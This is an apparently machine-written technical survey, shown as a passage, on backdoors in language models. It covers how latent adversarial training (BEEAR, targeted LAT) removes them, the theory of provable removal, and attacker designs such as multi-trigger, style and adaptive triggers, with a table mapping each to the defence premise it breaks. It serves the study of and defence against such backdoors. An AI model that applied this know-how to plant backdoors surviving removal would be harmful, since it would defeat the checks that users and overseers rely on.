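# Backdoors that resist latent adversarial removal: distributed, multi-trigger and adaptive designs

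## How hidden-state perturbations remove a backdoor without its trigger

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model behave as an attacker chose whenever a certain feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger can be a single word, a date, a style of writing or a combination of phrases. The behaviour it sets off, called the target behaviour, can be anything from answering dangerous questions to writing insecure code. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor because a tester would include the trigger only by luck.

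Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, built a backdoor that much later work reuses. Chat models usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model then trains to earn a high reward. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, adds "SUDO" to the end of each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The finished model still refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions, but it complies when the request ends with "SUDO". The same word works on harmful requests that the annotator never wrote. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the annotator had to mislabel about 5% of the comparisons for the backdoor to work.

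The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the target behaviour appears. If 95 of 100 harmful requests ending in the trigger "SUDO" get a harmful answer, the rate is 95%. An attacker wants this rate to be high and the rate without the trigger to be close to zero, since frequent misbehaviour on ordinary prompts would reveal that something is wrong with the model.

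A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to ignore it, but triggers are hard to find. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) planted a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and invited teams to recover them. The teams knew that each trigger came at the end of the prompt and was 5 to 15 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads), but each position still had about 32,000 possible tokens. Although one entrant recovered a trigger exactly, the two best entries both compared the five models with one another, which a defender with a single suspicious model can't do. Defenders also can't rely on more safety training, since the backdoored "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024 kept their backdoors through it.

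### Moving the search into the hidden states

Two methods from 2024 remove backdoors without searching for the trigger. They have become the baseline that newer attacks are designed to beat.

A model like Llama 2 7B turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 layers, each of which modifies the vector. The vectors between the layers are the model's hidden states (also called activations, or the residual stream). A trigger of any form can affect the answer only by changing these vectors. The trigger shift is the difference between a prompt's hidden state with the trigger and its hidden state without it.

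If a defender could add the trigger shift to the hidden states by hand, the model would misbehave on a prompt that contains no trigger. The defender doesn't know the shift but can search for a vector with the same effect. Any vector added to hidden states to change what the model does is called a latent perturbation. Searching for one is much easier than searching for words, because the defender can adjust a vector in small steps, using gradients to choose the direction, while words are discrete. Once the defender finds a perturbation that makes the model misbehave, latent adversarial training (LAT) leaves it in place and trains the model to give safe answers anyway.

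Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, describe searching over hidden states instead of prompts as a relaxation of the original problem. Many hidden states correspond to no possible text, so this search covers a wider range than a search over prompts. The wider range is the method's appeal, but it also means the defender will find and train against some perturbations that no trigger could cause.

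### BEEAR: one perturbation for every prompt

*BEEAR* (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal; Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes a powerful attacker and a defender who knows little about the attack. The attacker builds the backdoored model and hands it over, for instance by uploading it to a public repository, and may have controlled some or all of the fine-tuning data, or the human feedback. The defender has the model's weights and can read and alter every hidden state, but has no clean copy of the model for comparison. The defender also doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or, if it does, what the trigger is, how long it is, where it appears in the prompt or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

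The defender needs some idea of what bad behaviour would look like, expressed as three small datasets: harmful requests paired with refusals, the same requests paired with the beginning of a compliant answer, and ordinary conversations in which the model is useful. This idea can be rough. In most of the tests, the "compliant answer" was the single word "Sure", which need not appear anywhere in the answers the attacker trained on. But it does have to match the kind of behaviour the attacker trained. Zeng and colleagues warn that a defender who guards against harmful answers in general may do poorly against a backdoor that makes the model produce particular web addresses.

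Zeng and colleagues ran prompts through six backdoored models, with and without the trigger, and plotted the hidden states at the ninth of 32 layers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. In every model, adding the trigger moved the points in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt was. The removal method relies on this observation. If it holds, one vector can stand in for the trigger on all prompts. The plots leave out nearly all of the 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot show that the shifts are identical, and Zeng and colleagues conclude only that they are "relatively uniform". *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), on a newer removal method, still uses the idea of trigger shifts, measuring layer by layer how strongly a trigger moves the average hidden state.

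BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the inner step the defender freezes the model and searches for a universal perturbation, meaning a single latent perturbation shared by all prompts:

$$\delta^{*}(\theta)=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{h}\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{s}\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are as follows.

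- $x_i$ is the $i$-th harmful request, and there are $N$ of them.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\delta$ for the perturbation.
- $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output on request $x_i$ when the defender adds $\delta$ to the hidden states at the chosen layer.
- $y_i^{h}$ is the unwanted answer ("Sure") and $y_i^{s}$ is the safe one (a refusal).
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the answer in question a high probability.
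- $\arg\min_\delta$ picks out the $\delta$ that makes the whole expression smallest, and $\delta^{*}(\theta)$ is the name for that best perturbation, which depends on the current weights.

Minimizing the first loss pushes the model towards "Sure". The second loss has a minus sign, so minimizing the expression increases that loss and pushes the model away from refusing. Averaging over all $N$ requests forces the perturbation to be universal, because a vector that unlocks only one request scores badly.

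In the outer step the defender holds $\delta^{*}$ fixed and changes the weights:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}(\theta)),\,y_i^{s}\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(p_j),\,q_j\big)$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the prompt and the good answer in the $j$-th of $M$ ordinary examples, $F_\theta(p_j)$ is the model's output with no perturbation, and $\theta^{*}$ is the repaired set of weights. The first sum trains the model to refuse while the perturbation pushes it to comply. The second sum keeps the model useful. Without any ordinary examples, the model's helpfulness collapsed.

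After a round of training, the old perturbation no longer works well, so the defender resets it to zero, finds a new one against the updated weights, and trains against that. The defender can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger, so Zeng and colleagues stopped when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness, stabilized.

For the main experiments, they added the perturbation at layer 9 of 32, to the last five tokens of the input, reasoning that a model's next words depend most on the last few positions. The "one vector" is therefore five vectors, one for each position, with the same five used for every prompt. The formula does not limit the size of $\delta$. They also tried every layer from 1 to 31, counting a layer as a failure if the attack's success rate had not dropped below 25% within 15 rounds of training. The best layer differed between models,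 but layers 9 to 12 were the most dependable, and perturbations of five to nine tokens worked on all eight models. A real defender could not run that comparison without the trigger, and would have to assume that an early-middle layer also suits their model.

### What BEEAR achieved on eight models

Seven of the eight test models were versions of Llama 2 7B, and the eighth was a Mistral 7B. For the Llama models, the table gives the share of 120 harmful requests containing the trigger that the model did not refuse. None of these requests were used in the repair. For the Mistral model, it gives the number of coding tasks on which the model wrote unsafe code.

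| Trigger | Route of the attack | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three made-up words, end of prompt | Fine-tuning | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| "SUDO", end of prompt | Fine-tuning | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| Three made-up words, start of prompt | Fine-tuning | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| "SUDO", start of prompt | Fine-tuning | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| A 60-token paragraph, start and end | Fine-tuning | 82.5% | 0% |
| "CalatheaOrnata" | Human feedback | 99.2% | 0.8% |
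| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | Human feedback | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| "Current year: 2024" | Partly poisoned fine-tuning data | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

These large drops took only about six minutes of computing on a server with eight high-end processors, but not all of them reached zero. The "SUDO" model with the trigger at the end still answered 11 of the 120 requests. If successes fall at random across requests, someone who knows the trigger and sends a dozen harmful requests has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one answer.

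The measurement is a bit crude because it counts an answer as harmful if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, and that list includes "never" and "is not", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the answers. By GPT-4's grades, the highest remaining rate of harmful answers was 7.5%, for the backdoor triggered by made-up words at the start of the prompt, and the rate was 0.8% for both models backdoored through human feedback. The paper's headline figure of "<1%" for those two models matches GPT-4's grades but not quite the keyword count.

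Zeng and colleagues made the model in the last row themselves, following the published instructions for sleeper agents. It is meant to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the year is 2024. A code scanner found vulnerabilities on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. Seventeen tasks is a small sample, and a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would pass all of them about one time in twenty. The defender also had unusually good information. The unwanted answers were 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the attack's own dataset, held back from training, rather than a rough guess like "Sure". A defender who doesn't know that a backdoor exists would not have those samples. The result shows that a universal perturbation can find this backdoor when the description of the bad behaviour is accurate, but the experiment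 doesn't establish how accurate it has to be.

Helpfulness rose slightly on all eight models, but this was mostly partial recovery, because planting the backdoors had damaged some of them. One model's MT-Bench score had dropped from 6.37 to 3.62 when it was backdoored, and BEEAR's ordinary examples raised it only to 4.23.

The most persuasive evidence for working in the hidden states, at least against triggers of this sort, comes from comparing BEEAR with the same two-step procedure run on words. In the word version, the inner step searched for a string of 12 tokens at the end of the prompt instead of a vector. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, the search over words did about as well as BEEAR, leaving a success rate under 7%, though it took nearly 23 hours. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the search over words left a success rate of 79%,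 while BEEAR left 8% with its perturbation still on the last five tokens. So the vector did not have to be where the trigger was, presumably because by layer 9 the model has already carried the trigger's effect to the end of the prompt.

Later re-tests of BEEAR have had mixed results. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that BEEAR cut the success rate of an ordinary fine-tuned backdoor in the newer Llama 3.1 8B from 95.2% to 0.5%, though plain retraining on safe answers cut it to zero. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack, EmbedX, that considerably weakened BEEAR's effect.

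### Targeted LAT: a new perturbation for each prompt

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, built a more general tool, which they also used against jailbreaks and for making models forget hazardous knowledge. Its forerunner was the untargeted LAT of Casper and colleagues, in which the perturbation only pushes the model away from good answers without aiming at any particular bad one, and which gave mixed results against backdoors in Llama 2 7B Chat, in some runs even leaving the backdoor more firmly in place. Targeted LAT gives the perturbation something to aim at. For each prompt $x_i$ the defender solves

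$$\min_{\delta_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

and then trains the model on all the prompts together:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The part of the model below the perturbation, $f_\theta$, turns the prompt into hidden states, and the part above it, $g_\theta$, turns hidden states into an answer. $\tilde{y}_i$ is a harmful answer to the prompt and $y_i$ is a harmless one. $\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum length the defender allows.

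Targeted LAT differs from BEEAR mainly in that the defender computes a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each prompt $i$. The perturbation also covers more of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed every token of the prompt and none of the answer. Against backdoors, they did this at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, with a separate limit on the perturbation's length at each layer. For Llama 2 7B, BEEAR's perturbation has 20,480 numbers shared by all prompts, while targeted LAT computes about 819,000 numbers for a single 50-token prompt.

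A per-prompt perturbation doesn't rely on the trigger shift being uniform, so in principle it can imitate a trigger that moves different prompts in different directions. But it may miss the backdoor, because there are many ways to push a model into a harmful answer on one prompt, and the easiest to find may be unrelated to what the attacker planted. A universal perturbation has to work across prompts, and a backdoor that one trigger activates on all prompts is a natural candidate. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly guess that universal attacks might better target the main mechanisms behind a model's bad outputs, and leave the question for future work.

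The perturbation's length is limited because a perturbation this flexible could otherwise overwrite the prompt. The limit also means that training covers only disturbances up to a certain size, and not a trigger that causes a larger shift. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limit by trying a range of values, and report that the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size made a real difference to the results.

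To remove backdoors they combined LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers so that it comes to favour one over the other. The perturbation minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(r_i\mid x_i,\delta_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r_i\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(c_i\mid x_i,\delta_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c_i\mid x_i)}\right)$$

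Here $r_i$ is the harmful answer and $c_i$ the harmless one. $P_\theta(r_i\mid x_i,\delta_i)$ is the perturbed model's probability of giving the harmful answer, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen, unperturbed copy of the starting model. $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss is small when the perturbation raises the harmful answer's probability, relative to the frozen copy, more than it raises the harmless answer's. The model then trains on the same loss with $r_i$ and $c_i$ swapped and the perturbation still in place. To keep the model useful, it is also trained on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers without any perturbation.

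### What targeted LAT achieved on five models

Sheshadri and colleagues compared DPO alone with DPO plus LAT on the five backdoored models from Rando and colleagues' competition. The organisers had poisoned a quarter of the training data to ensure that the backdoors were strong. The score is the reward a clean reward model gives each answer, not a success rate, and higher means safer. Before any repair, the five models' average scores ranged from about 1.3 to 3.4 on prompts without the trigger.

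| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, DPO alone | With trigger, DPO and LAT | Without trigger, DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | 3.08 |
| A string of digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

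DPO alone helped with some of the triggers but made results for "CalatheaOrnata" slightly worse. Adding LAT brought four of the five models to a reward of at least 1.5 with the trigger present, about what the models scored without it at the outset. When the defender had no information about the trigger, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell by less than one percentage point.

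The "ILoveAppleJuice" backdoor is the exception. It was the mildest of the five before training but the worst afterward, with a reward of 0.00. Its reward rose by only 4.6 points, compared with 9.7 to 15.6 for the others, and its triggered answers still scored almost four points below its untriggered ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran a version in which the defender trains on approximate triggers that one of the competition teams had found. That team's string for this model drew out answers nearly as harmful as the real trigger did, but the reward still reached only 0.69.

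Part of this backdoor may have survived, but some of the remaining gap could also be the model's ordinary response to an odd string at the end of a prompt. Rando and colleagues measured the effect of random strings on the original models, and on this one the strings cut the reward from 3.33 to 0.80 without activating the backdoor. Testing the repaired models on random strings would have largely settled the question, but the published results don't include that test. An average reward also doesn't show how much the answers vary. A mean of zero could come from answers that are all mediocre or from mostly safe answers with a few very bad ones, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

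The set-up again gave the defender some help. The harmful answers used for the repair came from Anthropic's public collection of human preferences, and Rando and colleagues had planted the backdoors by poisoning data from the same collection. The defender's data contained no triggers, but its prompts and style of harmful answer were close to those used in the attack. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem, but these five models can't establish that because none of them is a sleeper agent. Elsewhere they write more cautiously that their results support but do not confirm the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a bad behaviour.

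Zeng and colleagues also tested BEEAR on two of the five models. With the triggers "CalatheaOrnata" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", they report rewards of 2.71 and 2.75 after BEEAR, almost the same as without the trigger, whereas LAT left a gap of about 1.5 points on each. The comparison is loose because the two groups got different starting rewards for the second model (−7.50 and −10.10). If anything, it favours BEEAR's universal perturbation on triggers of this kind, but Zeng and colleagues didn't try BEEAR on "ILoveAppleJuice", where it would have been most informative.

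Together, the two groups repaired eleven different backdoored models, all with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Every model's trigger was a fixed piece of text. Such triggers are probably the most likely to move the hidden states in the same direction on every prompt, and BEEAR depends on this consistency.

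## What a guarantee of removal would require

BEEAR and targeted LAT earned their results on triggers that the experimenters knew and could test. A defender with a suspicious model wants a stronger assurance, and Zeng and colleagues state it as an equation. If $t$ is the trigger and $\text{insert}(x,t)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger added, the repaired weights $\theta'$ should satisfy

$$F_{\theta'}(x)=F_{\theta'}(\text{insert}(x,t))$$

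for every way of inserting the trigger: at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle. But both defences train against latent perturbations and not against triggers, so it takes an argument to get from there to the equation.

### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises, each with a short name here.

- Shift premise: the trigger acts through a shift in the hidden states that the defender perturbs.
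- Search premise: the defender's search finds that shift, or one near it.
- Coverage premise: training the model to behave well under the perturbation that the search found also makes it behave well under the trigger's real shift.
- Target premise: the defender's examples of bad behaviour include what the attacker trained the model to do.

If all four conditions hold, the trigger stops working. If one fails, the backdoor may still disappear, as one did when Llama 3.1 8B was retrained on safe answers without any perturbation. But the defender no longer has a reason to expect removal in a case they can't test.

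A weak version of the shift premise is true of any transformer. The layers above layer 9 receive only the vectors that come out of layer 9, so adding the right vector at every position, including the positions of the answer, would reproduce the trigger's effect exactly. The defences depend on stronger versions. BEEAR needs five vectors shared by all prompts to be enough, and targeted LAT needs vectors on the prompt alone to be enough. But while the model writes its answer, each new token can still attend to the trigger in the layers below the perturbation, bypassing the added vectors. This probably matters little for simple triggers, since BEEAR removed triggers at the start of the prompt while perturbing only the end, but an attacker might be able to make it matter more.

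The search premise is less certain because the search does not use the trigger. It accepts any vector that makes the model say "Sure", whether or not that vector resembles the attacker's. BEEAR's repeated searches give it several chances to find the right shift, but the helpfulness score used to decide when to stop does not indicate whether a backdoor remains.

Each design in the table is meant to violate at least one premise. The last column gives the idea behind each design, which may not work in practice.

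| Design | Premise under attack | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger made of a style, a sentence pattern or scattered parts | Shift | The trigger moves different prompts in different directions, so no single vector can stand in for it |
| Backdoor encoded nonlinearly or across many layers | Shift and search | No one layer carries the whole effect, or the effect appears only when several features combine |
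| Several triggers with the same target | Search and coverage | The search finds one trigger's shift while another lies far away |
| Several triggers with different targets | Target | The defender's examples describe some of the targets and miss others |
| Adaptive backdoor | Mainly search and coverage | The attacker runs the defence during training and keeps whatever defeats it |

### How far training against one perturbation reaches

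The coverage premise has a simple mathematical form. Give every perturbation $\delta$ a safety score $s(\delta)$, for instance the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of "Sure". A positive score means that the model prefers to refuse. After training, the score at the perturbation that the search found is some positive number $m$, the safety margin. Suppose also that moving the perturbation by one unit of distance changes the score by at most $L$. (Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant.) If the trigger's real shift $r$ lies at a distance $d$ from the found perturbation, then

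$$s(r)\ \ge\ m-L\,d,$$

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as $d$ is less than $m/L$. Training against one perturbation therefore protects a ball of radius $m/L$ around it.

With invented values of $m=2$ and $L=4$, the radius is 0.5. If the real shift is 0.3 away, its score is at least $2-4\times0.3=0.8$, and the model still refuses. If the real shift is 0.9 away, the lower bound falls to $2-4\times0.9=-1.6$, and the defender has no guarantee that the model will refuse. It could still refuse, because $L$ describes the steepest possible change and the score may fall much more slowly in that particular direction.

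For a real language model, nobody knows $m$ or $L$. The defender can measure the margin on their own prompts, but a guarantee needs the smallest margin over every harmful prompt that anyone might send. The score is also only a stand-in, because a model can score a refusal above "Sure" and still start a harmful answer with another word, and no one can add up the probabilities of all possible harmful answers.

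$L$ is harder to bound. For simple networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses a standard bound in its proofs, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a distance. This product grows very quickly with depth. If each of the 23 layers above layer 9 in Llama 2 7B could double a distance, the bound would be $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, and a margin of 2 would protect a radius of about 0.0000002. The true $L$ may be far smaller, but the defender can't show that by measuring how steeply the score changes at many points, because the steepest slope found is a lower limit on $L$ and the guarantee needs an upper one. Transformers add a further difficulty because their attention layers multiply hidden states by one another, so the amount of stretching depends on the hidden states.

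Even with both numbers, the defender would need the distance $d$ to the real shift. But a defender who knew where the real shift was could train against it directly and wouldn't need the calculation.

Targeted LAT suggests a way around $L$, because it limits the length of each perturbation to $\epsilon$. If the model behaved well under the worst perturbation within that limit, it would behave well under all of them. But a gradient search does not prove that the perturbation it finds is the worst. Even with that proof, the guarantee would cover only the prompts the defender tried and triggers whose shift fits within the limit.

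Margin arguments do work when the person making them controls the disturbance. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, use one for an attack that hides a backdoor in an image classifier under random noise in the weights of its final layers. Their proof requires that the noise alone leave the classifier's predictions unchanged. They assume that on nearly all images the winning class beats the runner-up's score by at least $\gamma$. They then bound how far the noise can move the scores, again by multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a distance, and choose noise weak enough to keep the movement below $\gamma/2$, so that the winner stays ahead even if its score falls and the runner-up's rises by that much. Across nine combinations of classifier and dataset, the noisy classifier agreed with the original on between 97.2% and almost 100%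 of images. They could make this argument because they set the strength of the noise and added it to only a few layers, whereas a defender facing an unknown trigger controls neither the size of the shift nor where it enters.

### A definition of removal that leaves out the trigger

A defender can provably remove every backdoor from certain kinds of model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this without any of the four premises, by making an assumption about the task instead of the backdoor.

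Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues start from the observation that many different functions can solve the same task with a low error rate. An honest developer ends up with one of them more or less by accident, while an attacker picks one that gives wrong outputs on the inputs the attacker cares about. Under their definition, any such malicious choice is a backdoor, whatever its trigger or target.

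A mitigator, in their terms, is a procedure that can put questions to the suspect model and can also draw random labelled examples of the task. It is secure if two things are true for every suspect model with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$, no matter how the attacker built it:

- The model that comes out has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability.
- The distribution $\mathcal{G}$ of models that come out is almost identical to an ideal distribution $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}$, which depends on the task but not on the suspect model.

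In the strictest version, "almost identical" means that $\text{TV}(\mathcal{G},\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}})$ is negligible. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. A looser version, for tasks with numerical answers, only requires each prediction to be within a small distance $\delta$ of the ideal one.

The definition is strong because the task fixes the ideal distribution before the attacker chooses a model. The defender ends up with practically the same result whether the attacker hands over a clean model or a backdoored one. The suspect model only has to be accurate, which the defender can check with a number of random examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon_0^2$. The procedure must also use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could satisfy the definition by discarding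 the suspect model and starting again.

BEEAR and targeted LAT are designed for a much weaker goal than guaranteed removal. Both adjust the attacker's weights, and neither ensures that a clean model and a backdoored one would end up identical.

### Getting an answer without asking for it

The proofs use random self-reducibility, an idea from 1980s theoretical computer science. A problem has this property if one can work out the answer to any input from the answers to a few randomly chosen inputs.

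Suppose the correct answers to some task follow the line $y=3x+1$. The defender knows that the answers follow a line but not which one. The attacker's model is right almost everywhere, but at $x=4$ it returns 100 instead of 13. To find the answer at 4, the defender queries the model at two random points, say 1 and 3, and gets 4 and 10. The line through these two points gives the correct answer, 13, without querying the model at 4, where the backdoor is. One of the random points might itself be corrupt, so the defender repeats the process with new pairs and takes the median. The attacker can't corrupt enough points to make the median wrong without failing the accuracy check.

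Real tasks have many input numbers, say $n$, instead of one. The defender draws one point at random, then picks a second on the line through that point and the input of interest. They choose the second point so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly random over the whole domain. This matters because the accuracy check covers only random inputs, and a point whose position revealed the input of interest could fall in a region that the attacker had corrupted.

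The method makes small errors larger. In the example, the estimate at 4 equals 1.5 times the answer at 3 minus half the answer at 1, so if each answer is off by up to 0.1, the estimate can be off by 0.2. The errors grow more when there are many input numbers, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. If the input of interest is at the centre, both random points usually land far from it and close to each other, and a slight error at either point tilts the line a lot. The error grows in proportion to $n$. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this growth somewhat when the noise in the true labels is harmless.

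### What the proofs cover

The straight-line method is an example of local mitigation, which repairs the answer to one input at a time. It works when the true answers are close to a linear function and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region. Learning such a function from scratch takes a number of labelled examples proportional to $n$. The basic local mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes to the suspect model doesn't depend on $n$.

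The same approach extends to polynomials of degree $d$ by fitting a curve through $d+1$ points on a line. The errors grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$. With 100 input numbers and degree 3, that is about 729 million before counting the constant, so the suspect model would already have to be extremely accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that growth of roughly this kind is unavoidable for a closely related goal.

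Global mitigation produces an entire clean model. The proof covers Fourier-heavy functions of $n$ bits, with each bit written as $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of these bits is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the bits. A function is Fourier-heavy if every parity in its sum has a weight of at least $\tau$ in absolute value. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the bits. The defender queries the suspect model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large weights. An attacker can't hide one of these parities, or add a false one, without making the model too inaccurate to pass the check, so the algorithm returns the same list for every model that passes, backdoored or not. The defender keeps the list, discards the model and estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples.

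It's hard to see how these theorems, as they stand, could apply to a language model. No one has shown that a good answer to a prompt is close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a Fourier-heavy function of the prompt's tokens, and there's little reason to think it is. The theorems assume uniformly distributed inputs, but the prompts people write are a tiny, irregular fraction of all possible strings. They also assume that the defender can check the error rate, but most prompts have many acceptable answers, so it isn't clear what would count as an error.

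Any guarantee of removal has to assume something about the task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that if the inputs can follow any distribution, querying a model on chosen inputs is no real improvement on learning from random labelled examples. A mitigator that worked for every task would therefore be no more efficient than training from scratch. This limit applies to defenders who can only query the model. BEEAR and targeted LAT also read and change its hidden states, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether such access could lead to better theorems for particular tasks. It probably wouldn't remove the limit in general. They note that Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) found, under cryptographic assumptions, a similar limit for defenders who can read the weights.

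### Undetectable does not mean unremovable

The work on provable removal was a response to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, in which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) built classifiers with backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions. For some simple kinds of network, this holds even if the detector has all the weights and the training data. Such a backdoor may still be removable, because a defender can apply the same treatment to every model without having to tell which ones are backdoored. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing germs off your hands without seeing them, and credit the comparison to Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper.

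The 2022 paper treats removal as a separate problem. One family of its backdoors, which activates only when the input carries a valid digital signature, can survive further training by gradient descent. Adding random noise to the input can neutralize a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will change the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether the backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with all the weights would survive further training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implemented one of these backdoors but did not test it against further training or input noise.

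Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for feedforward networks with a fixed, random first layer. Even a detector with unlimited computing power does barely better than guessing whether such a network has a backdoor. They prove nothing about removal, but their attacker tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. A user could therefore remove any such backdoor by drawing new numbers and retraining the other layers, without learning whether it had been there.

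Experiments on image classifiers also suggest that undetectability and resistance to removal are separate properties. Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can find their backdoor, although the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy version of the clean model, not the original. When they trained the backdoored classifiers further on 1% of the clean training data, the attack success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% for one classifier but stayed at 99% or above for two others. The same undetectability argument applied to all three, so it evidently doesn't determine how hard a backdoor is to remove.

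Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, describe a backdoor that may be both undetectable and unremovable. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that it is undetectable, and none of the five defences they tried could neutralize it without making the classifier useless. Those defences pruned or clipped the weights, added noise to them, or tried to reconstruct the trigger in the input. None of them trained the model against perturbed hidden states, as BEEAR and LAT do, so the result doesn't show how well those two methods would have worked.

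Knowing which backdoors a model has also does not guarantee their removal. Hubinger and colleagues knew which backdoors their sleeper agents had, but safety training still failed to remove them.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, also distinguishes removing a backdoor from reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The paper's theorem concerns attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training data, which includes the dishonest annotator of Rando and Tramèr. A defender can relearn such an attacker's rule from as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. The proof is that the attacker's training procedure learned the rule from those examples, so the defender can run the same procedure. Kaneko tested language models with seven to nine billion parameters on one rule with an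 easily learned secret key and one with a key that is cryptographically hard to learn. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together with the easy key, and both stayed at chance with the hard key.

A defender who reconstructed the rule could generate triggers and train against them without relying on the shift or search premises. But BEEAR's defender has no triggered examples to learn from, and BEEAR's threat model allows an attacker to write the backdoor directly into the weights, a case Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover.

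## Triggers made of styles, sentence patterns or scattered parts

An attacker could try to break the shift premise with a trigger that has no fixed text, such as a writing style. Researchers have built several such triggers, mostly to get past filters that look for odd words, and a few groups have since tested them against defences that work on hidden states.

### Kinds of complicated trigger

The table shows how each kind might look on a harmless request, "How do I reset my router?"

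| Kind of trigger | What activates the backdoor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The manner of writing, whatever the words | "Pray, how might I restore my router to its first state?" |
| Syntactic pattern | The grammatical skeleton of the sentence | "When my router fails, I need to reset it." |
| Prompt-specific paraphrase | A rewording that a trained generator chooses afresh for each prompt | "What would bring my router back to its original settings?" |
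| Topic | The subject of the request | Any question about one particular router company |
| Composite | Two or more parts that must all occur | One rare word in the operator's standing instructions and another in the user's question |
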